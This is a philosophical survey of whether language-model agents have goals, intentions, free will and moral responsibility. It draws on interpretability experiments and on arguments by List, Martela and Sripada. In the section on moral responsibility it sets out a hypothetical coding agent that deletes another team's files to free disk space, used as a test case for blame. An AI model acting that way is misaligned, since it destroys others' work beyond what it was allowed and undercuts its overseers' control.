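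History explains why the neuron responds to that pattern. According to Potter and Mitchell, a food chemical means something good to a bacterium because moving towards it helped the bacterium's ancestors to survive. Learning can also give things meaning within a single lifetime. Since survival depends on how the whole organism fares, the meaning belongs to the whole organism. This account differs from the enactive definition, which depends only on how a system is organised now. A bacterium that came together by chance, like Swampman, would be an agent under the enactive definition, but on Potter and Mitchell's account nothing would yet mean anything to it.

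Potter and Mitchell don't claim that only living things can be agents, and a computer could meet several of their conditions. They think the fifth is true of every physical system. Computers meet the sixth because they treat slightly different voltages as the same digit. Training also gives a machine a history that explains its responses. The first two conditions are harder to meet, since most computers do no work to keep themselves in existence.

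Not everything a living organism does is an action. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) argues that the evidence doesn't support the literal claim that developing organisms purposively control their own development. An embryo may not be trying to grow a hand, even though it maintains itself in a highly organised way.

### Could a goal be independent of survival?

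A functionalist can accept most of this biology. Animals probably want things because doing so helped their ancestors stay alive. That explains where goals came from, but it doesn't show that survival is part of what a goal is. For example, people enjoy artificially sweetened drinks that contain no calories. Their taste for sweetness presumably exists because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but their desire for the drink is still real, because it combines with their beliefs to guide what they do.

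People can also want things that threaten their survival. A hunger striker carefully regulates her behaviour in a way that harms her body. If all norms came from keeping the body alive, her refusal to eat would be a malfunction.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), the enactivists Barandiaran and Rama argue that habits can maintain themselves much as living bodies do, because acting on a habit strengthens it. One habit alone does not make a person, but a large web of habits that support one another can form an identity with its own norms. A hunger striker may therefore be preserving her identity at the expense of her body.

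The answer is plausible for hunger strikes, though rather strained for someone who idly throws a pebble at a post. It also weakens the case against machines. If a self-sustaining web of habits can have norms that need not serve the body's survival, it is hard to see why the web must be in a living body. Barandiaran and colleagues thought robots might be a good way to study this kind of agency.

The objection that a machine's goals come from outside has a similar weakness, because many human desires come from natural selection and others from parents and teachers. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that an agent can adopt norms from outside and make them its own. So the origin of a goal can't be decisive, and critics need to explain what adopting a goal involves and why a machine couldn't do it.

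Dung argues that a theory of agency should allow for agents with different origins and made of different materials. Otherwise, a machine that behaved and functioned exactly like a human being would not count as an agent, which he finds implausible. An enactivist could accept that consequence, or deny that such a machine is possible without something very like a metabolism. But the functionalist account of goals is more convincing. Self-maintenance gives a system something to lose, and that may well be how goals first arose. Yet a system that represents an outcome, works towards it and adjusts when it fails still seems to have a goal, even if the outcome makes no difference to its survival.

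### Does an agent need a body?

People with locked-in syndrome can still decide what to say and spell it out with their eyes, so an agent doesn't need to be able to walk or reach.

Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, extends the case by giving such a patient a brain implant that lets her control a machine across the room. The machine isn't attached to her, but Miller still counts her as embodied because she can sense the world and directly control something in it. Miller also considers a being that has only ever lived in a simulated world. It can't control physical objects, so Miller denies that it is embodied but accepts that it could be an agent. Miller concludes that agency requires a *sense* of embodiment, which means being able to sense and affect a world outside oneself, whether or not that world is physical.

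An agent needs a world outside itself, where its expectations can turn out to be wrong. If you throw a ball in a dream, your own brain produces both the throw and the ball's flight, but in a simulation that somebody else runs, the ball may miss. Miller thinks agents learn to control their actions by comparing the results they expected with the results they got, and that they can't do this if they generate both.

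This seems right as an account of how agents learn to act on the world, but less convincing as a condition that every act must meet. Miller sets purely mental acts aside, arguing that they can't be checked. But someone counting backwards from 300 in sevens in her head can lose her place, notice, and start again. A patient who could no longer move even her eyes could do the same, and she would be counting on purpose.

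Software can meet Miller's requirement without a body. A program that moves a file, checks whether it arrived and tries again if it didn't is dealing with something outside itself that may not respond as intended. Barandiaran and Almendros object that models that take in images still don't explore, because their actions don't determine what they see next. That is true of a model that labels a photograph, but when a model operates a web browser, its clicks determine which page it sees next.

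Locked-in syndrome shows that an agent need not have a body it can move, so the lack of one doesn't by itself rule out software as an agent. The case doesn't refute enactivism, because the patient still has a living body that maintains itself.

### Could an unconscious system have reasons?

*Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience, such as the taste of coffee to the person drinking it. Some philosophers, including Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget, think that all original intentionality depends on it. One argument is that facts about causes and training don't seem to fully settle what the feeding robot's state K is about. But when a woman consciously thinks about a kiwi, what she is thinking about seems quite definite to her. If only experience can settle what a thought is about, a machine without experience has no thoughts of its own, and so no intentions.

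Her certainty doesn't show that experience settles the matter, though. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He might have had the same experience when he thought of either, but his thoughts were about different trees because other people used the two words for different trees. What a thought is about therefore depends at least partly on things outside the thinker's experience.

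Another argument for requiring consciousness is that if a consideration moves you without your being aware of it, it may seem to act on you instead of being your reason. This would explain why the motor computations that guide your arm when you reach for something aren't your reasons for reaching. But Dung's requirement that you be able to reflect on your reasons explains this equally well, and reflection isn't by definition the same as consciousness.

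Dung gives two reasons for defining agency without mentioning consciousness. First, consciousness is hard to study, so if agency depended on it, we would be equally unsure which animals and machines were agents. Second, with a separate concept of agency, researchers can explain differences between systems that they would miss if they only had a concept of consciousness. These are good reasons to define agency this way, but they don't show that an unconscious being could act intentionally, which Dung says remains an open question.

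A woman who intends to visit her sister on Saturday still intends to while she is in dreamless sleep on Thursday night. Anyone who ties intention to consciousness must therefore allow for intentions that are not conscious at the time, perhaps because they could become conscious later, as Searle held. Potter and Mitchell go further, saying that most of the reasons for which organisms act are not conscious. But they count whatever makes a bacterium swim towards food as a reason, and a critic could reply that this causes the movement but is not a reason *for the bacterium*.

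Cases of unconscious action are more direct evidence, but none is conclusive. The psychologists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner studied a woman with brain damage who couldn't say which way a slot was tilted, yet turned a card to the correct angle when she posted it through the slot. Unconscious vision guided her hand, but she knew that she was posting a card and meant to do it. A driver may arrive home with no memory of the last ten miles, but he may have been conscious of the road and then forgotten it. Sleepwalkers can carry out quite complicated tasks, but it is uncertain how much they experience, and people seldom think they meant what they did.

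These cases suggest that much of the control of an action can be unconscious, including many of the details that make it succeed. But the people in them are conscious at other times, and could have acquired the relevant goals and skills then. No human case can show whether a system that had never experienced anything could intend its actions.

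## Do current language-model agents have intentions?

Nobody knows whether language models experience anything. But if an intention is a state defined by what it does, researchers can look for intentions in a language model without first settling whether it is conscious. They can also examine a model more closely than a person, because they can record and alter the numbers inside it while it runs.

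### From predicting text to acting

A language model is a large neural network that calculates how likely each *token*, a word or part of a word, is to come next in a text. Given "To be or not to", for example, a model might assign the highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). A program then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

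The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, which many layers update in turn using earlier tokens. These temporary numbers are the model's *activations*. Its *weights* are the lasting settings that determine how the activations change, and they normally stay fixed after training. Engineers first adjust the weights to make the network better at predicting enormous amounts of existing text. They then train it further on examples of good conversation and on people's rankings of its answers.

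Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for the argument that a language-model agent can't reason or plan because all it does is predict the next token. This leaves out the training that comes after next-token prediction, and takes the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection shaped people by how well their ancestors reproduced, but reproduction is a poor description of what someone is doing when they play the piano.

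A language model becomes a *language-model agent* when a program runs some of the model's output as commands. If the model writes a command to test some software, the program runs the test and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model can also save notes to a file and read them later, which gives it a memory.

### What would have the intention?

The trained network is one candidate for what has the intentions, but its weights are more like a person's abilities and standing tendencies than her intentions. The same weights can be used in thousands of conversations at once, to write a poem in one and play chess in another, and they contain no commitment to winning that particular chess game.

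Another candidate is the character whose words the model produces. Developers train a chatbot to write the part of a helpful assistant, and users can ask it to write other parts. To write convincing lines for a murderer, a model has to keep track of what the murderer intends. So researchers who find an intention represented inside a model still have to work out whose it is, and often it is the user's. Kwon (2026) reports in *They Infer What You Meant* that models represent what people mean by a message more reliably than they act on it. For example, someone shares a finished project, and the model criticises the code.

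A model could be playing a role and still mean some of what it writes. An actor who points a prop gun on stage doesn't intend to rob anybody. But if a man plays a bank robber in a real bank, with a real gun, and leaves with the money, he can't show that the robbery was unintentional by saying he was in character. A model that writes a hacker's lines in a story is like the actor, while one whose commands run on a real computer is closer to the man in the bank. It also matters what the system takes its situation to be, because a man who believed the bank was a film set wouldn't intend a robbery.

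The third candidate is the whole running system, which includes the network, the program that picks tokens, the text so far, the tools and any notes. A plan in its notes can guide what it does hours after the model wrote it. Such a plan is more like an intention than a shopping list is, because it is part of the system that reads it and acts on it, much as Rosie the repair robot did with its stored intentions. The running system therefore seems the best candidate for having lasting intentions, although the states that guide its next few words are inside the network.

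In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question in a similar way. They treat questions about representation as primarily about the network, and questions about action as about the chatbot built on it. They also suggest that each session with a chatbot may produce a separate agent. For example, a session that is playing chess with you has the goal of beating you, but no interest in a poem from another session yesterday.

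### What a model represents

A system can't intend to win a game unless it has states that are about the game. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the main theories of what makes a state about something, and argue that language models meet all of them:

| Condition | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Researchers could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, a model trained on text |
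| These states affect what the model does | Altering them changes the output in the expected way |
| They take part in something like ordinary reasoning | A small network first memorised sums and then learned a general method for adding |
| Their structure matches what they represent | After seeing numerical codes only for reds, GPT-3 could match codes to blues |
| A process of selection produced them | Training keeps the settings that reduce error |

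Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. Othello is a two-player board game with 64 squares. The researchers trained a network on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to continue games with legal moves. They then trained a *probe*, a separate small network, to predict from the first network's activations alone whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

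This result alone doesn't show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board. Its activations might only preserve the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and compute the board from that list. So the researchers altered the activations to change the encoded colour of a square. Othello-GPT's next moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that board. After training only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, the network also did equally well on games that began with the fourth.

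Later work found that Othello-GPT chooses its moves partly through thousands of narrow rules, so its reasoning looks less tidy than a person's. It still seems to have something like a belief about the board. But a belief isn't an intention, and a network can learn to produce legal moves without preferring either side to win.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that desires and intentions require.

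### Do their goals stay the same?

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to attributing goals to language models is that a small change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour. If a system pursues one thing when asked politely and another when asked bluntly, it is hard to say what it wants. They also point out that an agent's goals come from the user's instructions, that each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and that training may produce a patchwork of tendencies rather than a settled ranking of goals.

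The behaviour of coding agents, by contrast, is evidence that they have intentions. They divide a large objective into smaller ones, write code, test it, and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find this hard to dismiss, and the evidence has become stronger. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. During these tasks they read a huge amount of new text, including error messages, manuals and other people's code. If an agent's goal changed whenever the wording around it did, the agent would rarely finish. The argument from instability therefore no longer works against goals *within* a task, though it still works against goals that are supposed to last from one task to the next.

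The other doubts are weaker. Like an agent, an employee gets many of her goals from someone else's instructions, and she still intends to carry them out. A lack of memory between sessions makes it hard to attribute lifelong desires to an agent, but Bratman's intention to fly home on Sunday had to last only until Sunday. An agent that keeps notes can also resume the previous day's work.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention another way to deal with instability, which is to hold that the model always has the same underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. This could be true, but almost any answer might please somebody, so the proposal explains something only if it predicts which changes of wording will change the model's answer.

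Finishing a long task does not prove commitment. The original request usually stays in the text the model reads, or in its notes. A system that reconsidered everything at each step could reread the request, reach the same conclusion, and carry on. It would persist as a chess program does, choosing each move anew without being committed to any later one.

### States that direct instead of describing

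A belief that there is beer in the fridge ought to match what is in the fridge. An intention to put beer there ought to change what is in the fridge. The example comes from *Iwan Williams*, a 2026 episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, in which the philosopher of that name explains his search for intentions in language models. He looks for states that have five typical features of intentions:

1. They direct what the system does.
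2. They can concern the distant future as well as the next moment.
3. They can be abstract, as when someone intends to get a well-paid job but has no particular job in mind.
4. They involve commitment, so they settle what to do and resist reconsideration.
5. They play a part in planning, by calling for means and ruling out conflicting intentions.

One of his candidates is the *function vector*, which Eric Todd and colleagues identified in 2023. A model that reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" will probably continue with "down", because it has picked up that the task is to give opposites. The researchers extracted a pattern of activations that occurs when a model is doing this task. They then gave the model only the word "common" and inserted the pattern, and the model produced "rare". Other patterns made it translate English into Spanish or name a country's capital.

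A function vector makes the model do something with the word "common" rather than describing the word, and makes it do the same with words that weren't in the original examples. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) takes this as a sign that function vectors may play part of the role of intentions in guiding action.

One could object that a light switch also directs what happens but represents nothing. Zina Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, points out that philosophers have mostly studied states that describe the world, and asks what would make a directive state a representation. The function vector is a better candidate than the switch because "give the opposite" is a general instruction that the model has to apply to each new word, and the rest of the network has to compute what satisfies it.

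Williams's other candidate comes from research that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025. The researchers gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A state that stands for "rabbit" was active before Claude had written any of the second line, rather than only when it reached the rhyme. That state made "rabbit" a more likely ending and also influenced the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed the state, "rabbit" became an unlikely ending.

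The model's internal state did more than predict that the line would end in "rabbit". It also helped to produce a line in which that word made sense, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Whether such states predict or direct depends on what the model is doing. During training on somebody else's poem, they can only anticipate what comes next, because the poem is already written, but when the model writes a poem, the same states determine what it writes.

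Williams argues that if a state's function depends on what it was selected for, states that developed only to predict existing text might direct output as a side effect, without having the function of directing it. He suggests that some models may have directive states in this stronger sense and others may not, depending on whether their training involved generating text. Most chatbots have been trained on answers they generated, which people or programs then rated, so they are more likely to meet this requirement.

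### Is the rhyme a commitment?

Williams calls his verdict a mixed bag. The candidates do fairly well on everything except commitment. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, illustrate this problem with a couplet that could end in either "hat" or "cat". The state for "cat" still influences the line after the model has apparently chosen "hat", whereas a person who has decided on one option is supposed to be no longer influenced by the others.

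Friedman and Duede reply that human planners do something similar. People know that plans can fail, so they often carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B available. Someone who intends to take the bus to the airport may wait at a stop where she could also find a cab. The chance of finding a cab affects where she waits, but she still intends to take the bus.

The reply shows that a model could have an intention and still be influenced by an option it had rejected. It doesn't show that the model has an intention, because two competing impulses, with no decision between them, would also produce a line that suits both words. If the woman at the bus stop has settled on the bus, she lets an earlier cab go unless something has changed, whereas someone who hasn't made up her mind might take it. A similar test for a model would be to give it a chance to use "cat" a little early and see whether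 it keeps going towards "hat".

The plans in these studies are also very short. Friedman and Duede estimate that the model plans ten or more tokens ahead, about the length of a line of verse. Within that distance, the model chooses means to an end, since it picks words that make the word "rabbit" fit.

### Can a model tell what it meant to say?

A language model's explanation of what it meant might be based on the state that produced its words, like the list Anscombe's shopper buys from, or on its own output, like the list a detective makes by watching what the shopper buys. In 2025, Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

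In one experiment, researchers showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for a word that came to mind. They then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as if it were the model's reply, and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident, but it could have worked this out by rereading the conversation and seeing that "bread" didn't fit.

So the researchers inserted the pattern of activations for "bread" into the model's processing of the text before the reply. The words in the conversation stayed the same, but now the model tended to accept "bread" as its own. In 50 pairs of sentences and words, the matching pattern reduced its disavowals more than a random one did. Inserting the pattern later, while the model was processing the question about what it had meant, had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to decide whether it meant a word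 partly by checking what it had been about to say.

This is closer to the shopper than to the detective, but the study uses "intention" to mean only the model's prediction of its next word, which a chatbot normally goes on to say. That is much less than a plan. The model also invented reasons why "bread" had come to mind, when in fact researchers had put it there. People sometimes invent reasons too, as in the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed.

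A different experiment shows how unreliable this self-knowledge was. The researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought", inserted a pattern for one of 50 words, and asked whether it detected anything. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the pattern and named the word about 20 per cent of the time. A trial counted only if the model reported the pattern before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the "thought" from its own output. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The same patterns didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it more agreeable.

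The two most capable models in the study showed the most self-knowledge, but among the others, self-knowledge was not closely related to ability. The study also does not establish whether models connect such states to the assistant character in particular, rather than to the user or anyone else in the conversation.

### Comparing a plan with what an agent does

A state that lasts for one line of verse tells us little about an agent that takes many steps. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigating a grid, to compare its actions with what they could read from its activations. The model saw the whole grid as text, including the walls and the goal, and moved one square at a time.

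The agent chose the best available move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids, which were 7 squares wide, and 79 per cent of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't just following a habit such as going right.

Some grids had a locked door and a key. The agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent picked up the key in only 17 per cent of runs. By Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, this suggests that the agent had mostly been fetching the key to open the door. But 75 per cent of the agent's bad moves on grids without a door were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training that keys in games are worth having.

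The researchers then used probes to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid, and recovered about 70 per cent of the squares. The reconstruction placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it blurred the walls. The researchers could then check whether a bad move was sensible given what the agent "believed". Averaged over the different grids, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be luck, since on an open grid two of the four moves often lead towards the goal. Still, the result suggests that many of the failures came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

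They also tried to read the agent's next ten moves from its activations before it made the first. Just before the model wrote out its reasoning, a probe could predict the first move 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five moves in a row 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for five in a row by random guessing. But routes often continue in the same direction, and a probe could do better than chance just by learning this. After the model had written its reasoning, the first move became easier to predict (66.5 per cent), but sequences of five or more became harder.

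The agent showed at best a faint trace of a longer plan. Arghal and colleagues also altered the activations to move the agent or the goal in its "map". Most importantly, changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map didn't affect the agent's choices. They could change its behaviour only by altering all the layers at once, and only in the text of the grid or just before the move. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, altering the representation of the board changed the moves. The researchers could read a map and something of a plan in this agent, but they didn't show that either one guided its behaviour.

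### Can looking inside settle the matter?

Friedman and Duede argue that findings of this sort can't identify beliefs or intentions without much more evidence about behaviour. A probe in a single setting may show that a model treats a statement as true, but it can't show whether the model believes the statement or only *accepts* it for practical purposes, as people sometimes do. For example, a lawyer may plan her case on the assumption that her client is innocent. We find out whether she believes it by seeing what she does outside court, where less depends on the assumption.

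Results also depend on the concepts researchers look for. In Othello-GPT, labelling squares as "black" or "white" gives very different results from labelling them as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Friedman and Duede borrow an analogy from neuroscientists who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They propose instead varying the requests given to a model, along with its tools and memory, and watching what it does. They think this could answer most practical questions without deciding whether the model has mental states.

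Friedman and Duede are right that a probe isn't enough, but behaviour alone can mislead too, as it did with GPT-4 and the C-4 instructions. The most convincing experiments combine the two, as when researchers inserted a function vector and watched the model switch to giving opposites. Friedman and Duede's strongest objection is that these experiments are narrow, since a state that guides one line of a poem may do nothing comparable when the model is writing software.

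None of these studies has found the kind of intention that words may need in order to have meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have the right ones. On one traditional view, someone who asserts something intends her listener to believe it. A state that makes a line end in "rabbit" is not an intention to make anyone believe something. The experiments therefore don't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye, though they make it harder to say in advance that a language model can't have intentions of any kind.

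### Which roles of an intention do these systems fill?

The answers differ for the states inside a network and for an agent that spends a day on a task with tools and notes:

| Role of an intention | States inside the network | Agent working on a long task |
|---|---|---|
| Directs what the system does | Yes | Yes |
| Concerns later actions | Yes, about a line of text ahead | Yes, through written plans |
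| Leads to a search for means | Yes, in choosing words that suit a rhyme | Yes, in dividing a task into smaller ones |
| Rules out conflicting options | Only partly, since rejected options keep some influence | Plausibly, but without a direct test |
| Resists reconsideration | Not shown | Not shown, because the agent can reread its instructions |
| Lets the system say what it is doing | Sometimes, for a single word | It can report its plan, but such reports may mislead |

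On a functionalist view, the properties in the first three rows are enough for a simple kind of intention. The landing system at Sydney airport had roughly these properties, plus a rule that kept it to the landing order it had chosen. A language-model agent can pursue far more varied goals and find means that nobody listed for it. But Rao and Georgeff's programs had their commitment built in, where anyone could inspect it, while any commitment in a language-model agent would have to come from training or from the plan in its notes.

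Researchers could test whether a coding agent's plan works as an intention. When the agent was halfway through a job, they could offer it a method slightly better than the one it had chosen, and on other runs a much better one. If it kept to its plan in the first case and changed it in the second, it would be treating the plan as Bratman thinks people treat theirs. If it switched in both cases, it would be choosing afresh at each step. The researchers could also change a line of the written plan while leaving the original request alone. If the agent then followed the altered plan, the plan would be guiding its work. If it went on as before, the plan would only describe what it was going to do anyway.

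## Can a computational agent be morally responsible?

Suppose a coding agent runs out of disk space halfway through a job and deletes another team's files to make room. Its notes list whose files they were, and it would have left them alone if someone had cleared the disk first. This is good evidence that it deleted them on purpose. The other team will be angry, but it isn't obvious that they should be angry with the agent.

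According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, judging someone morally responsible roughly means attributing certain powers to her and seeing her behaviour as the result of her using them. Philosophers who disagree about whether machines can be morally responsible mostly disagree about which powers are required.

A *moral agent*, who can properly answer for what she does, is different from a *moral patient*, whose interests count for their own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some language-model agents may already be moral patients. Their main example is a simulated town whose inhabitants each have a file of memories, goals and plans in plain English, which a language model reads and updates. One inhabitant had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, so it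 invited the others and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it wanted to hold the party on most theories of desire, and that on one popular theory of wellbeing, a life goes better the more of its desires are satisfied. They deny that the agent would also have to be conscious. If an unconscious being that otherwise worked like a person acquired a single unchanging experience of a white field, they argue, this would hardly make its successes start to matter. A critic can reply that a different experience, such as being glad about the party, would make a difference. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim only that such agents are likely enough to be moral patients to call for caution. Even if the party planner is a moral patient, that alone would not make it a moral agent.

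### Could a deterministic agent have done otherwise?

We usually excuse people who had no alternative. List makes having alternatives one of three conditions for free will:

1. *Intentional agency*: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities*: there are different things it could do.
3. *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

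These conditions fit distinctions that judges already draw. Someone who plans a crime meets all three, while someone who hurts another person while sleepwalking does not. List thinks free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, since a chimpanzee probably has free will but can't think about right and wrong.

He explains causal control with the example of raising his arm to vote in a committee. His intention to vote makes the difference if he would not have raised his arm without it, and would still have raised it with the same intention in similar circumstances. The exact state of his brain is too detailed to make the difference, because his arm would still have gone up if a few neurons had fired slightly later. Similarly, the coding agent controlled the deletion if its goal of making room, rather than a particular pattern of voltages, made the difference.

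The second condition looks harder for a deterministic program to meet. As Yudkowsky explained it, saying that a planner "could" reach a state means only that it would reach that state if it took a certain action. List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, finds such conditional readings too weak to support free will. He requires the alternatives to be really open, and he thinks they can be even if physics allows only one next step.

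List's argument depends on the difference between describing a system in full physical detail and describing it as an agent. Suppose a robot at a junction could be in either of two physical states, p and q. From p it will certainly turn left, and from q it will certainly turn right. At the level of agents, p and q are the same state, since in both the robot is at the junction, wants to reach the station and hasn't yet decided on a route. Its state as an agent therefore leaves both turns possible, even though its physical state determines which one it will make. List argues that the possibilities at the level of agents matter for free will, rather than the physical ones, because explanations of actions rely on them. For example, when political scientists explain why people voted for one party, they assume that those people could have voted for another.

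*Incompatibilists*, who think determinism rules out free will, say that the second future appears only because the description leaves something out. They think the robot is really in p, and from p it can't turn right. Peter van Inwagen's *consequence argument* makes the same point about people. If the distant past and the laws of nature together imply that you raise your hand now, and you aren't responsible for either of them, then you aren't responsible for raising your hand. List answers that free will is a feature of agents, not particles, so what the particles must do is irrelevant to what the agent can do.

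That answer explains how people can sensibly talk about options without knowing any physics, but it is less convincing as a basis for blame. If the robot's wants and beliefs are the same in p and q, then something else settles which way it turns, and the turn seems to be a matter of luck. List could reply that the options are open only until the robot forms an intention, which then controls the turn. But how the robot came to form that intention would still be a matter of luck.

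List thinks an agent can be predictable and still have free will. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but the choice is still his. Similarly, when the Church asked Martin Luther to renounce his criticisms, Luther supposedly declared "Here I stand; I can do no other." List thinks Luther could have renounced them, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

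McCarthy was willing to say that chess programs have free will. List disagrees, because we can explain a chess program by a fixed rule that pairs each position with the next at least as well as we can by treating it as a chooser. He admits that the explanation may still involve choice if the only way to state the rule is to say that the program plays whichever move it values most. His standard is still stricter than McCarthy's, because he grants a system free will only if treating it as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than any alternative. He leaves open whether any current system meets this standard, but he doesn't think it matters that many of them wait for a prompt, since a hibernating animal is also inactive for long periods.

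### Do language-model agents already have free will?

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, goes further and argues that agents built on language models already have free will. Martela applied List's conditions to two systems and concluded that both met them. One was Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It uses GPT-4 to set itself tasks, and when it crafts a new item, it saves the instructions as a reusable skill. The other was Spitenik, an imaginary military drone. The Debrief quotes Martela as saying that we have to assume the latest agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them.

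Spitenik is hypothetical, so it can show only what a drone would need in order to have free will. The claim that existing systems have free will therefore depends on Voyager, which supports it fairly well by List's criteria. Voyager has options and chooses among them because of its goal, and nobody could predict how it plays by tracing the arithmetic inside GPT-4.

Martela calls this *functional* free will, as opposed to physical free will. An incompatibilist will say the label concedes that this is not the free will blame requires, because blame requires that the act was open given the entire past. No amount of observation could show that about either Voyager or a human player, so the objection gives us no reason to treat them differently. List dislikes the label for a different reason: it makes free will at the level of agents sound like an inferior version of something else.

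A more specific worry about Voyager is that its engineers gave it its final goal, which is to discover and accomplish as many different things as possible. It chooses whether to mine iron or build a furnace, but not whether to explore.

### The agent that can only choose cheese

Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a talk from May 2026, turns this worry into an argument that doesn't mention determinism. It concerns an agent in a small world that contains cheese and grapes. The agent's reward function gives it 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes, and with practice it learns which moves lead to which. It may still end up with grapes because it slips, or because it hasn't yet learned where a path goes. But once it knows where the paths go, and as long as it makes no mistakes, it will always go for the cheese. Sripada reasons as follows:

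1. An agent of this kind can't knowingly and competently act against its reward function.
2. It can't revise its reward function by learning, because learning uses that function to tell success from failure.
3. So if its reward function ranks bad outcomes above good ones, it can't knowingly and competently do good, and it can't learn to.
4. Intuitively, such an agent is not morally responsible for the bad things it does.

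Sripada concludes that no artificial agent with this architecture can be truly responsible. Many cognitive scientists think that people have the same architecture, and if so, people can't be truly responsible either. Sripada treats whether people have it as an open empirical question.

Sripada allows that people acquire new interests. A boy may become devoted to the Detroit Lions because he enjoys displays of athletic skill and his father's company, and the football team offers both. On this account, such attachments form on an innate basis, though nobody is born with a reward for the Lions themselves.

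Sripada considers five ways the agent might escape. Giving it a much larger world doesn't help, because it will rank a million options by the same standard. Having it sometimes pick the other option at random makes it less predictable but no more responsible. It could learn its reward function instead of starting with one, but then it would need a higher standard for comparing candidate reward functions, and that standard would be fixed.

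The fourth suggestion is to reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires, and let it work out what that is. It might start by deceiving people whenever this was useful, then stop after asking whether everyone could adopt the same principle. Sripada replies that an agent that aimed to do whatever its selfish interests required could follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion about deception without being motivated by it.

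The last suggestion is that an agent with bad aims might come to have good ones, much as a person who starts with badly mistaken probabilities will reach the right ones with enough evidence, unless she began by treating the truth as impossible. Sripada thinks this compares the wrong things. The person's probabilities change as she learns, so they correspond to the values that the agent learns to put on its actions. The reward function corresponds to her standard of accuracy, by which she judges one set of probabilities better than another, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

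These answers seem right about size, randomness and higher standards, and the point about probabilities is illuminating. The answer about morality is weaker. It shows that the selfish agent can't respond to moral reasons, but the agent whose aim is to do what morality requires can respond to every moral reason it can recognise. So the argument excuses the selfish agent but not every agent that learns from reward. To excuse them all, Sripada would have to say that the moral agent isn't responsible because it didn't choose its aim. But this is very close to Galen Strawson's principle that you are responsible for acting on your preferences only if you are responsible for having them, and Sripada wanted an argument that didn't rely on that principle.

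To say that the agent "can't" walk to the grapes means only that it wants cheese and so won't go there. Nothing blocks its way. Luther likewise refused to renounce his criticisms because of what he believed. A kind woman may be unable to bring herself to torture a cat, and we don't think her any less kind for that.

At the same symposium, de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, questioned whether rewards are what people aim at. On this view, a reward signal is evidence about what is valuable, just as the image on the retina is evidence about how far away something is. Someone who wants a donut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, even though she hasn't tasted anything. If so, she can knowingly act against her reward signals, just as people can act against what they see when they recognise an optical illusion. But de Font-Reaulx also holds that what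 the mind is trying to estimate, which he calls *basic value*, never changes. Sripada could therefore restate the argument with basic value in place of reward.

### Does a trained model still pursue its reward?

Sripada's first step assumes that an agent's reward function captures its aims. Developers use rewards to adjust a model's weights during training. Afterwards they can delete the reward function, and the model will run exactly as before. Whether it still pursues what they rewarded depends on its trained weights.

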